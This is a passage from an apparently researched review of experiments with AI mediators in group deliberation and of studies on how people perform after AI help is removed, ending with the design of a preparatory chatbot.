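| Devil's-advocate message in favour of another candidate | Quick agreement without objections | Active disagreement, or no proposal to challenge yet |

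All three scores were also lower at the start of a discussion and soon after a similar intervention. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. Before posting it, the system checked the chat again. If anyone had written in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started over.

| Result | No AI | Private mediators | Shared mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
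| Groups in which all three members chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Private facts shared about the best candidate, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Messages agreeing on a candidate, compared with no AI | – | +57% | +59% |
| Repetition of facts everyone already had, compared with no AI | – | −52% | −38% |

Mediation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.69. This is a large improvement, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 6.28. Only the shared mediator significantly increased the number of private facts mentioned, and only the private mediators significantly reduced repetition. However, the two types didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results don't show that they worked in different ways. Participants preferred the shared mediator, and some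 of those with private mediators disliked that each member received different messages.

### Where the better decisions came from

The extra facts explain little of this improvement. For each group, Córdova and colleagues counted how many members had enough information by the end, from their own sheets and everything in the chat, to see that candidate A was ahead. The table shows how many of the groups with each count chose A unanimously.

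| Members who could see that A was ahead | No AI | Private mediators | Shared mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| One | 5 of 20 | 12 of 27 | 7 of 18 |
| Two | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Three | 9 of 15 | 10 of 12 | 13 of 19 |

If the groups with the shared mediator had brought out the same facts but succeeded only as often as unaided groups in the same position, about 16.5 of the 46, or 36%, would have chosen A (5 × 1/8 + 18 × 5/20 + 4 × 0/3 + 19 × 9/15). The extra facts therefore account for only about 3 points of the 24-point gain. For the private mediators, the same calculation gives 32%, so the facts account for none of the gain. These figures are rough because some cells contain very few groups, but they suggest that the mediators mainly helped groups to use the facts they had and to agree.

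At that stage the software did some of the members' work. It was instructed to list in each summary how many exceptional ratings each candidate had so far, and the correct choice was the candidate with the most. A member who trusted the summary could vote correctly without keeping track of the ratings. Almost everyone in the mediated groups received at least one summary. Members may also have reasoned better because a devil's-advocate message slowed them down, but the system could send any mediated group all three kinds of message, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A version that nudged and questioned people but never counted for them would be better evidence about their skill.

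Only a unanimous vote counted as correct, so a mediator could also have raised the score just by helping people agree. The shared mediator's instructions also listed the topics each member had private facts about, though not the facts themselves, which is an advantage it wouldn't have in a school hall.

### More facts without better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a less encouraging result. The researchers recruited 1,475 people, and 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host an international sporting event. Each city's score was its number of favourable facts minus its number of unfavourable ones. With all the facts counted, Eldoron scored 6 and its nearest rival, Myloria, scored 2. But each member received only some of the facts, and on those alone Myloria scored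 highest.

Some groups had no help. Others saw one message before they began, urging them to get everyone to share what they knew. A third set had a human facilitator, a sixth participant with no special training. The rest had an AI mediator running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The core instructions for both the human and the AI were to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons. The AI wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it.

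| Share of groups in which | No help | One message | Human facilitator | AI mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added at least one new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts shared put the best city ahead | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI mediator shared 2.9 more of the 30 facts than unaided groups, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. They didn't write more messages, and their most forthcoming members shared no more facts than before. The gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. One likely reason is that the AI addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. The AI had no facts of its own, so the members did the extra sharing themselves, but it identified who wasn't participating.

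The AI mediator didn't measurably improve or harm decisions, because the differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. In 63% of its groups, members had shared enough to put the best city ahead, but only 23% chose that city. Members didn't feel they had contributed more, find the discussion more productive, or become more willing to work with the same group again. They thought the AI was better than the human facilitators at drawing out information and summarising it, but also more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the humans. One person felt pressured, "like it singled me out".

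### Why the two experiments may differ

About a third of unaided groups made the right choice in each experiment, so Córdova and colleagues' task wasn't simply easier. The groups may have failed for different reasons. In the hiring task, the three members' sheets favoured three different candidates, including the right one, so much of the difficulty was agreeing on a choice. In the city task, all five sheets favoured the same wrong city, and in 254 of the 281 groups every member reported the same decision afterwards, so a mediator that helps people agree could do little for most of these groups.

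The tasks also required different kinds of judgement. Software can count exceptional ratings in a summary, and the count determines the answer. The groups choosing a city had to weigh humid weather against friendly residents, and they seem to have paid too much attention to their first favourite, a bias that collecting more facts doesn't correct. A one-point change in Myloria's score was nearly twice as strongly associated with the final choice as a one-point change in Eldoron's.

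Córdova and colleagues credit the design of their mediator, which could challenge an early consensus and stayed silent when no intervention scored highly. The earlier mediator spoke on a timer and was not instructed to play devil's advocate. This explanation is plausible, but Córdova and colleagues also used a newer model and smaller groups, and paid a bonus for the right answer, whereas Alsobay and colleagues paid everyone a flat fee. Testing both mediators on the same group task would show how much the design matters. The city task may be the more worrying comparison for the residents, since neighbours often start with a shared assumption that none of them is inclined to question.

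### Feeling included and being included

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three deciding how to divide a real donation budget among charities. This is a matter of preference, whereas hidden-profile tasks have right answers. The 879 participants worked in three rounds, each with a five-minute text discussion and a different set of three charities. One experiment compared mediators running on three AI models. The other, with 675 people, compared a mediator that mostly summarised, a mediator that questioned weak reasons and hasty agreement, and no mediator.

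Neither mediator significantly increased agreement, but many groups agreed almost completely without one, which left little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having a mediator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. The transcripts don't support that impression. Members wrote an average of 14 messages per round with either mediator and 15 without, and how evenly messages were divided among them hardly changed. Participants' ratings after each round didn't improve either. On a five-point scale, they rated how far they felt heard at 4.4 with either mediator and 4.5 without.

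The mediators did change some decisions. Participants gave one charity, the Global Fund for Women, 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the questioning mediator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and they found the likely mechanism by reading transcripts. By repeating a member's proposed split, a mediator could make an unusual proposal look like a natural starting point. If the shopkeeper suggested spending 80% of a street budget on parking and an AI summary restated the figure, the other residents might start bargaining from 80%. The group might never notice this kind of influence, which depends on which proposals the software repeats.

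### A mediator that says less

One response is to make the mediator intervene less. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes GUIDE, a system that learns its own rules for when and how to intervene. The researchers first wrote separate instructions for an AI mediator in three kinds of task (an open discussion, a negotiation over money, and the choice of a charity) and recorded 432 conversations by groups of three. A language model then drew lessons from some of those conversations and the participants' feedback, and a further step turned the lessons into rules. Another model judged whether each new set of rules produced better interventions than the last. The process began with no rules and ended with 53.

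Many of the rules limit when the mediator speaks. It stays silent while people are exchanging messages quickly, waits when one member has asked another a question, and doesn't recap an agreement the group has already reached. When it does speak, it tends to ask one person one question.

The researchers tried the new rules in 462 conversations with new participants. The mediator sent 24.7% fewer messages than it had with the expert-written instructions (an average of 4.0 per conversation instead of 5.3) and used 29% fewer words. Participants reported less friction and anger (1.42 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.60) and felt very slightly more comfortable speaking. No task outcome changed significantly, but the rates of agreement were all somewhat lower. The share of negotiating groups that agreed on a valid division of the money fell from 84.6% to 76.8%, a drop that would matter if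 a larger trial confirmed it.

Friction may have fallen because members treated each other better, or only because the mediator had become less irritating. People had complained that the expert-written version was pushy and rushed them. Every group Liu and colleagues studied had a mediator, so their results can't show whether either version was better than none. They also tested the two versions in successive studies instead of assigning people to them at random, and participants in the second study started with lower expectations of AI.

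A quieter mediator gives members more chance to run the discussion themselves, but there is no sign that these members did. In the open discussions, they wrote an average of 5.86 messages each with the new rules and 6.14 with the old ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have used more of those messages to organise the discussion, but the researchers didn't measure that. Another way to leave the discussion to members is to use AI only beforehand, as Li and colleagues did with their chatbot for self-reflection.

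### Supplying a missing viewpoint

In Finland, a facilitator and rules kept like-minded groups from becoming more extreme. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI mediator could do the same by speaking for people who weren't there. They built profiles of typical viewpoints from a Dutch climate policy survey of more than 12,000 people. During a discussion, the AI identified a profile that nobody in the group represented, introduced it, and argued from its perspective using evidence from a prepared library. They compared this with a more conventional mediator that summarised the discussion and looked for common ground.

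Sixteen master's students in four groups took part in two 15-minute sessions, one with a conventional AI mediator and one with an AI mediator that added missing viewpoints. They discussed compulsory energy improvements to homes in one session and offshore wind power in the other. Every two and a half minutes, the chat paused for half a minute so the AI could post a message. With the conventional mediator, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, whereas most groups became more moderate with the one that added missing viewpoints.

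Participants also felt that the second kind of AI gave them more information and a better understanding of why others disagreed. They reported little difference in respect or empathy for people with other opinions. Xia and colleagues suggest that an invented person can supply an argument but lacks the social presence of a real one. If so, the residents might learn from an AI message why a delivery driver objects to closing the road, but the message would do less to improve their relations with a courier who lives on their street.

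All of these results are tentative. Sixteen students are far too few to show that respect and empathy stayed the same, and the experiment had no AI-free condition, so it compares the two mediators only with each other. The researchers call their findings descriptive. The division of labour is easier to judge. The software identified what was missing from the discussion and found the evidence, which are two of the harder tasks for a like-minded group. The members had to decide what to make of the argument. They may have reasoned better as a result, but they did not practise asking who was absent.

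### Early experiments and what followed

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first experiments with large language models in political conversation. In October 2022, the researchers paired Americans who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for rewording messages before sending them. A suggestion might restate the other person's point, acknowledge that the other view was legitimate, or make the message more polite. The writer could accept it, edit it or send the original.

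Writers accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. Their partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted pairs did. The partners were also more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views, by about 2.5 points, or about 6 points if the chat lasted long enough for all four planned suggestions. The writers didn't think the conversation was better, but they too became more willing to let opponents express and argue for their views. The suggestions had no detectable effect on anyone's views on gun laws.

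The software easily explains why the partners felt understood, since they were reading words that GPT-3 had generated to have that effect. The change in the writers is more interesting because they may have learned something from the suggestions, or may only have been responding to friendlier partners.

Later work suggests that better-worded messages can also improve the replies people write themselves. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, used a language model to write political messages that varied in tone, reasons and willingness to compromise, and asked people in the United States and Britain to reply. Together, these features made a high-quality reply roughly 1.6 to 2 times as likely and increased openness to other viewpoints, again without changing political attitudes. But people who reason well when others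 are courteous and open may not do so at a heated meeting.

Gelauff and colleagues recall that their early study of automated moderation (2023) found the Stanford platform comparable to an in-person event on a similar topic, with participants about equally satisfied. That study compared separate events, but researchers have since run two randomised trials. In Finland, Grönlund and colleagues (2024) assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the platform with only its software moderating. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions. In Nepal, Reul and colleagues (2026) found that this result mostly held on an audio-only version of the platform.

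These trials are good evidence that software can replace a moderator without changing people's final opinions. They provide less evidence about how much of the work of running the discussion the members did themselves. Moderators of deliberative polls already intervene as little as possible, so replacing them may take little away from the members. The Finnish trial didn't include an unmoderated group, so it can't show whether people could have managed as well by themselves.

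### One short session

In most of these experiments, strangers typed to each other only once. The groups choosing a job candidate talked for a median of less than eight minutes, and the pairs discussing gun laws exchanged an average of 12 messages. People who don't expect to meet again have little reason to work out how the others argue or to take on a role in running the group. Such short discussions also leave little time for a mediator to teach people anything or weaken their habits.

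The students in Xia and colleagues' experiment came from the same course and met twice, and Liu and colleagues' groups completed three tasks together, but an AI mediator was present every time. Argyle and colleagues contacted their participants again nearly three months later and found no evidence that the effects had lasted, but they measured attitudes and didn't ask anyone to hold another difficult conversation without AI suggestions.

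The charity experiment came closest to testing what happens when a mediator is removed. In its larger part, each group completed one round without AI and two with it, in random order, so some groups worked unaided after working with a mediator. Parisi and colleagues report that agreement rose slightly from round to round, but their main comparisons combine the unaided rounds regardless of when they occurred. Separating those rounds would still not fully show the effect of earlier mediation, because no group worked unaided in all three rounds for comparison. Córdova and colleagues warn that groups could grow used to such help and lose some of their ability to organise themselves. Their groups never met again, so it is unknown whether the 26 that succeeded with a shared mediator would have done better or worse than the others at a second decision without one.

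## What people can do after AI help is taken away

No published study appears to have given groups an AI mediator for several meetings, then tested how well they deliberated without it. The charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues came closest, but its published results don't answer the question. There appears to be no equivalent experiment with human facilitators either.

Research on AI mediators has not yet measured how people perform once the AI is taken away. Researchers have instead tested how well individuals do after losing AI help on tasks such as adding fractions, judging news stories and solving business problems. These studies are indirect evidence about deliberation, because nobody in them had to persuade or listen to another person, but several are large randomised trials.

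### Three trials with a chatbot that disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In each trial, some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the others did the same problems alone. In the two trials with fractions, the researchers had given the chatbot every problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

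| Trial | People analysed | Solved: had chatbot | Solved: worked alone | Skipped: had chatbot | Skipped: worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first fractions trial probably overestimates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this check by copying the chatbot's answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the chatbot, so the chatbot group kept more of its weak solvers.

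In the second trial, the researchers decided whom to exclude using three easy problems given to everyone before the chatbot appeared. They also gave the people working alone a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost something from the screen before the test. The chatbot group's shortfall on the test shrank from 17 points in the first trial to 6, which is about one fewer solved problem for every five or six people. Six points is the better estimate of how much a few minutes with a chatbot lowers people's scores on fraction problems. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

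Skipped problems count as unsolved, so extra skipping could account for up to about half of the shortfall in each trial (9 of 17 points, 3 of 6, and 7 of 13). The rest came from people who tried and got the answer wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than it used to. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of.

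The trials can't show whether the people who lost AI help had become dependent on it or had only missed some practice. Those who worked alone had just completed eleven or twelve fraction problems, and no group skipped that stage. Missed practice is a good explanation for the fraction results, because people get better at fractions by doing them. It is less convincing for reading, because five practice questions are unlikely to teach an adult much about comprehension. In the reading trial, the chatbot may have temporarily made people less willing to make an effort.

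### Asking for answers and asking for hints

In the second fractions trial, the harm was concentrated among people who had asked the chatbot for answers. The 61% of chatbot users who reported after the trial that they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who reported asking for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by people who had worked alone.

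This is a correlation, because participants chose how to use the chatbot. The other 12% said they had not used it, and they solved 89% of the test problems. That was 12 points better than the people who worked alone, who had also practised without help. So the people in each category probably differed from the start in ways that three easy problems didn't reveal. Someone who is confident with fractions has less reason to ask for the answer and will also do better on the test.

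In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) influenced how often people asked for help by deducting points for it. Their 124 participants solved puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects. Everyone worked unaided at the beginning and end. For the 20 minutes in between, some had no AI, while others could ask an AI for the position of one randomly chosen object. Each request took either 0.1 or 0.18 off the one point they earned for solving a puzzle.

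In the final unaided stage, people in all three conditions placed objects equally accurately, but those who had been offered cheap help were slower. They averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had no AI and 87 for those who had been offered expensive help. Over the whole experiment, the cheap-help group improved by 1.32 correct placements per minute and the group without AI by 1.95, although this difference passes only a lenient statistical test. If the difference is real, being offered cheap help made people improve less than they would have without AI.

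Wu and colleagues also measured what share of their time on each puzzle people spent working alone before asking for help. Those who spent a larger share working alone improved more, and the number of requests made no difference once the researchers controlled for this. Participants chose when to ask, so this is another correlation. But it fits the results of the fractions trial, and together they suggest that it matters whether people try a problem before getting help. A resident who has already tried to find a compromise may lose little by reading an AI mediator's proposal.

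### A month of judging the news

Judging whether a public claim is true is the closest of these tasks to deliberation. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four headlines with pictures, two real and two fake, on their own. They then discussed each one with a chatbot that could search the web and was instructed to persuade them of the right answer. Afterwards, they judged the same headlines again, and then judged some new ones without help.

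When participants started out wrong, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations with the chatbot, and their accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But they didn't get better at spotting fakes on their own. Their unaided accuracy was 6.8 points lower at the start of the last session than at the start of the first, though this fall could be due to chance. On the new items they judged just after talking to the chatbot, accuracy fell by 15.3 points over the month, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

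The lack of improvement is more convincing than the decline. The study had no comparison group that judged news for a month without a chatbot, so the lower scores could be due to boredom or to harder items later on. The researchers mention mental fatigue as a possible cause of the fall within each session. If using the chatbot had steadily weakened people's judgement, their accuracy should have fallen about as sharply at the start of each session as at the end, but it didn't.

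The result is a reason for the residents not to expect a fact-checking AI mediator to teach them to check facts themselves. It might tell them that the council counted the cars during the school holidays, and they would be right to change their minds, but they might still not ask when the council did its next count.

### Studies that found no harm

Not every trial found that people do worse after AI help. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to reply to an email from an imaginary boss. They had to work out from several documents what had gone wrong in a business and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which improved replies by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among people with more education.

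Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions without AI, including one where they had to explain the root cause of the problem. People who'd had the assistant did no worse than those who hadn't, and among the less educated, those who'd had it did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. Heavy users of the assistant did much better if they had also put sustained effort into the task themselves.

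This is good evidence that people can use AI heavily and still understand what they have produced. However, the questions were about the same business problem, so someone who had read the assistant's explanation already had most of what they needed. People in the fractions trials had to solve new problems. Cruces and colleagues also paid people according to how well they did, including on the unaided questions, whereas nobody in the fractions trials earned more by persisting. People may give up less easily when the result matters to them, but the trials differed in many other ways too.

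A trial with new problems also found no harm. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, gave people the closing stages of games of Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs on a board of 64 squares. In one group, 111 people could consult an AI assistant that knew the best move, and they finished with an average of 27.3 discs. Another 100 people played without the assistant and averaged 21.5. Everyone then played two similar positions alone, and the people who'd had the assistant averaged 0.25 more discs. The true difference could plausibly be from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more, so having had the assistant made little difference, if any, to how well people played alone.

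People who often asked the assistant what to play did better while they had it and worse afterwards. Those who explained their own thinking to it did better afterwards, but no better or worse while they had it. People who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages later averaged 1.8 more discs than people who had never had an assistant. The researchers found the same link between explaining and later performance in an earlier study of Connect Four, and it held after they allowed for several rough measures of initial skill. They didn't assign anyone to explain their thinking, so people who enjoy working out a position may do more of it.

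*Alfred* (Orlando, Groshev and Castelló Ferrer, 2026) reports the largest benefit of these trials, but it was also the smallest trial, with 36 participants. They worked on a quadratic equation with help from either ChatGPT on a laptop or Alfred, a robotic arm that projects AI-generated guidance onto the desk beside their written work. The two groups did about equally well with help, averaging 7.3 out of 10 with ChatGPT and 6.7 with Alfred. About 35 minutes later, they worked on another equation alone. The ChatGPT group's average fell to 4.4, while the Alfred group's was 7.0.

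Orlando and colleagues emphasise the benefit of putting guidance next to the work, but they also designed Alfred to give hints, formulas and similar examples instead of solutions. Either feature could explain the result, and so could the different AI models behind the two systems. Every group had AI help with the first equation, so it is also unclear whether ChatGPT held people back or Alfred taught them something. The comparison does show that scores achieved with AI help can be a misleading guide to what people can do without it, since those scores favoured ChatGPT.

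### Evidence over months and years

Most of these trials lasted less than an hour. A decline in willingness to persist might disappear by the next day, or it might grow with daily use. To find out, researchers have to follow people for longer, usually with less control over what participants do.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment by Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Some of its roughly 1,000 students had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics during one school term. They scored 48% better in practice with the AI, but 17% worse in exams without it. Liu and colleagues add that the harm was smaller among students whose version worked more like a tutor. They also cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui, *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, which found that undergraduates'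 performance suffered lasting harm after AI-assisted coursework.

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside an experiment, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent learning from word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% in college and 31% in high school, but hardly changed among fifth-graders. Response times for word problems didn't show this relative fall during supervised tests, which makes it unlikely that students had simply become faster.

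The researchers measured what students remembered using 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. Over the same period, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would take students from 70% correct to about 64%. The true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, where students could still use a chatbot, the odds rose by 85%.

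The records don't show which students used AI. The study times and test answers also come from separate datasets, so the researchers couldn't check whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later forgot the material. Still, it is hard to think of another change since ChatGPT's release that would make students faster at word problems only when unsupervised, and worse at them when supervised.

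These students were still learning mathematics. People who already have a skill might be safer, since they have less left to learn, or they might lose it through disuse. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) raised the concern about disuse for doctors at several medical centres. The study was observational, so other changes at those centres could also have affected how well the doctors worked without AI. Ordinary adults resemble both the students and the doctors when they deliberate, because they have years of practice at arguing with people they know, but most have never helped a room of strangers reach a decision.

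### What may carry over to groups

In most of the studies that found harm, AI supplied answers, and some AI mediators do something similar. Members of a Habermas Machine group read a compromise that the system has already found, much as participants in the fractions trials read a solution. But they have to write their own opinion first, so they do some thinking before they get help, and they write a critique afterwards. A moderator that asks a quiet resident for an opinion is more like a tutor giving a hint. The evidence from individuals therefore gives more reason to worry about software that drafts, summarises or weighs the arguments than about software that only prompts people to speak.

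The claim that members get less practice is the part of the argument that researchers have come closest to testing in groups. In *Human-AI Collaboration Reconfigures Group Regulation from Socially Shared to Hybrid Co-Regulation* (2026), Zhang, Meng and colleagues randomly assigned 71 university students to work in small groups with or without an AI agent. The groups discussed a case of academic misconduct and planned a shopping trip. The agent asked for reasons, invited people to speak and summarised, but did not supply solutions. The researchers analysed how the students managed their own discussion, excluding the agent's messages.

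Without the agent, 94% of the episodes in which students managed their discussion were purely joint efforts, such as agreeing together on which question to start with. With the agent, only 8% were, and 85% mixed joint management with one student directing or reassuring another. But students negotiated their strategy together about as often with the agent (about 83% of episodes) as without it (82%), so they hadn't left that work to the agent. Telling a struggling teammate what to try next is also a kind of practice.

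The figures are shares of episodes, so they don't show whether students with the agent managed themselves less often overall. The change from 94% to 8% is also surprisingly large for such mild prompts. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

Students who used AI for the content of their discussions described a clearer loss. In *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?* (2025), members of classroom debate teams said they grew more dependent on AI the more they used it. One said the team's focus on AI content "diminishes the importance of listening". Another said the team ended up reading the AI's script when it should have been summarizing its own discussion. These are a few students' impressions, and nobody tested the teams without AI. But the students describe their teams giving up a skill that no trial of individuals could measure.

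How much lower persistence harms a group depends on how many of its members need to keep trying. Suppose three residents each have a 77% chance of getting through a piece of reasoning, and earlier AI use reduces it to 71%, as in the second fractions trial. If the group needs only one of them to succeed, its chance of success falls from 98.8% to 97.6%. If it needs all three, its chance falls from 45.7% to 35.8%. The group would hardly be affected when noticing a flaw in a traffic count, which takes one person, but hearing out an angry neighbour takes everyone's patience, so a small loss in each person could greatly reduce the group's chance of doing it.

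This calculation assumes that each resident succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely in a conversation. The engineer's determination might keep the father going, or the father's impatience might end the meeting. Residents also have to live with their traffic scheme, so they have more reason to persist than someone paid a flat fee to solve fraction problems.

AI help seems likely to make people overconfident in group deliberation too. In the Othello trial, people who had been given the assistant rated their success on the unaided puzzles higher than the others did, although they had done no better. In the puzzle trial, people's scores with AI also overstated how well they later did without it. Residents who have signed a well-drafted statement could easily conclude that they are good at reaching agreement. Each member's confidence may reassure the others, and a town council that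 sees only the statement has no reason to doubt their ability.

### What may not carry over

When a group loses its AI mediator, its members can still help each other, unlike someone who loses a chatbot and has to work alone. Natali and colleagues (2026) gave logic puzzles to individuals and groups, with help from a simulated AI. Their results suggest that groups relied on the AI less than individuals did, and that talking to other people was more useful than the AI. If so, live discussion gives the residents some protection, because one of them can question a summary that another would have accepted, and they keep practising with each other while the mediator is running. People who only type to a mediator don't have this protection, so they are more like the people in the chatbot trials.

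AI help that ends before a discussion begins may even improve it, as Li and colleagues found with their chatbot for self-reflection.

The trials with fractions and logic puzzles may also exaggerate how much a group would learn by itself. In both, participants saw the correct solution when they got a problem wrong, so practising alone was a good way to learn. Groups rarely get such clear feedback. The residents may never find out that a better scheme was available, or that the courier went home feeling ignored. If they always let the same three people do the talking, a year of unaided meetings might only strengthen the habit, in which case they wouldn't have lost any learning by using an AI mediator instead.

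Many groups also have little skill to lose. Only about a third of the unaided groups studied by Córdova and colleagues chose the best candidate, although their members together had all the necessary facts. Such groups could still miss out on a lot of learning if good practice or training were available. The risk of dependence is greater for a group like the twelve residents, who have already learned to run a difficult meeting.

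If an AI mediator manages the speaking list for a residents' group for a year, the residents may all wait for someone else to start the list when the mediator is gone, even if each of them still reasons as well as before. A study that tested residents individually would not detect this loss.

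## How to design AI support that builds participants' skills

Software that supports group discussion can often either do a task or get a member to do it. For example, it could keep the speaking list or remind a member to keep it. This choice comes up before a discussion, during it, between discussions and over a series of meetings. The best evidence is about support given before a discussion. For the other stages, builders have to rely mostly on small pilots, case studies and research on individuals.

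### Seven minutes of questions before a discussion

A chatbot can help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. Li and colleagues tested this with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public. They rated how much they agreed with the policy, spent seven minutes on an activity, and then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without AI.

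The researchers assigned each person an activity at random. In 128 groups, every member talked to a chatbot. In 132 groups, every member wrote answers to three prompts, which asked what they thought and why, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how someone with a different view might argue. In the other 131 groups, members watched an unrelated video. The chatbot aimed to cover the same three prompts, so comparing the chatbot with the writing task shows what the conversation added.

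The chatbot had instructions to reply in two or three sentences and to stay neutral. It could ask once for the main reason behind someone's view, but not keep asking for more reasons on the same side. It could also ask the person to explain, step by step, how the policy would work in practice. Li and colleagues took this technique from Fernbach and colleagues (2013), who found that such explanations expose gaps in people's understanding and moderate extreme views. The chatbot could ask how an opponent might reason or introduce one competing consideration, but not raise a series of objections, which might make people defensive. If someone wanted a fact, it suggested a search instead of answering.

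One participant supported the Medicaid work requirement on the principle that people who receive help should contribute to society. When the chatbot asked how the requirement would work, the participant admitted to having thought about it only in the abstract. The chatbot then asked how the principle applied if people need to be healthy before they can work. In the group discussion, the participant said the requirement might unfairly hurt people too ill to work, and distinguished the principle from the problems of applying it.

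Groups whose members had talked to the chatbot scored an average of 0.23 points higher on the DQI than groups that had watched the video. That is 0.31 standard deviations, which puts about 62% of the chatbot groups above the median video group. The chatbot groups also outscored the writing groups by 0.27 standard deviations, and writing made no detectable difference compared with the video. A message gains two points on the DQI if it acknowledges an objection instead of ignoring it, so the chatbot's benefit is equivalent to two or three such messages in each ten-minute discussion.

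Li and colleagues explain the chatbot's advantage over writing with a theory that people reason best when arguing with others. People thinking alone tend to look for support for what they already think, whereas a chatbot's questions challenge them somewhat. Consistent with this, people who reflected in writing held slightly more extreme opinions afterwards than people who watched the video. Writing also seemed to help mainly the people whose messages already scored highest, while the chatbot raised scores at every level. The chatbot's broader effect is useful for a group like the residents, where three confident people might otherwise do most of the reasoning.

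### What the trial leaves open

The chatbot helped mainly in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start, where it raised the DQI by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the video. In the 88 like-minded groups, the estimated gain was close to zero, but the plausible range runs from 0.27 points lower to 0.32 points higher, so the chatbot may help those groups too.

It is also unclear which part of the discussion improved. Compared with the video, the chatbot did not significantly raise any single dimension of the DQI, although its effects on justification, counterarguments and compromise were all positive. Its advantage over writing is less certain than its advantage over the video, because it narrowly misses statistical significance when each member, rather than each message, is given equal weight.

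The same model, Gemma, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores might have favoured the style of reasoning it had encouraged. Scores from a second model, Gemini, correlated with Gemma's at 0.88 for whole groups, which is reassuring, but Google makes both models, so they may share biases. The human check covered too few messages to show whether Gemma's scores were biased.

The trial doesn't show whether people could prepare for another meeting without the chatbot, which is its main limitation for designers who want to build lasting skill. The groups held their discussions without AI, but they started within minutes of the chatbot conversations and never met again. The chatbot also spent the last two minutes of each conversation helping the person summarise their view, so some of the arguments people brought to the discussion may have started out as the chatbot's wording.

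Before the discussion, people who had talked to the chatbot reported more empathy for opponents, and a better understanding of their reasons, than people who had written alone. After the discussion, the three conditions were similar on most measures, apparently because the discussion itself gave the other two groups much of what the chatbot had provided. But the chatbot group still reported more empathy than the writing group and felt better prepared.

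The chatbot doesn't seem to have steered people towards particular opinions. About 30% of people changed their rating of the policy while talking to it, compared with 17% of those watching the video. But by the end of the discussion, opinions had moved by about the same amount in all three conditions. Comparing ratings wouldn't show whether the chatbot influenced which considerations people talked about.

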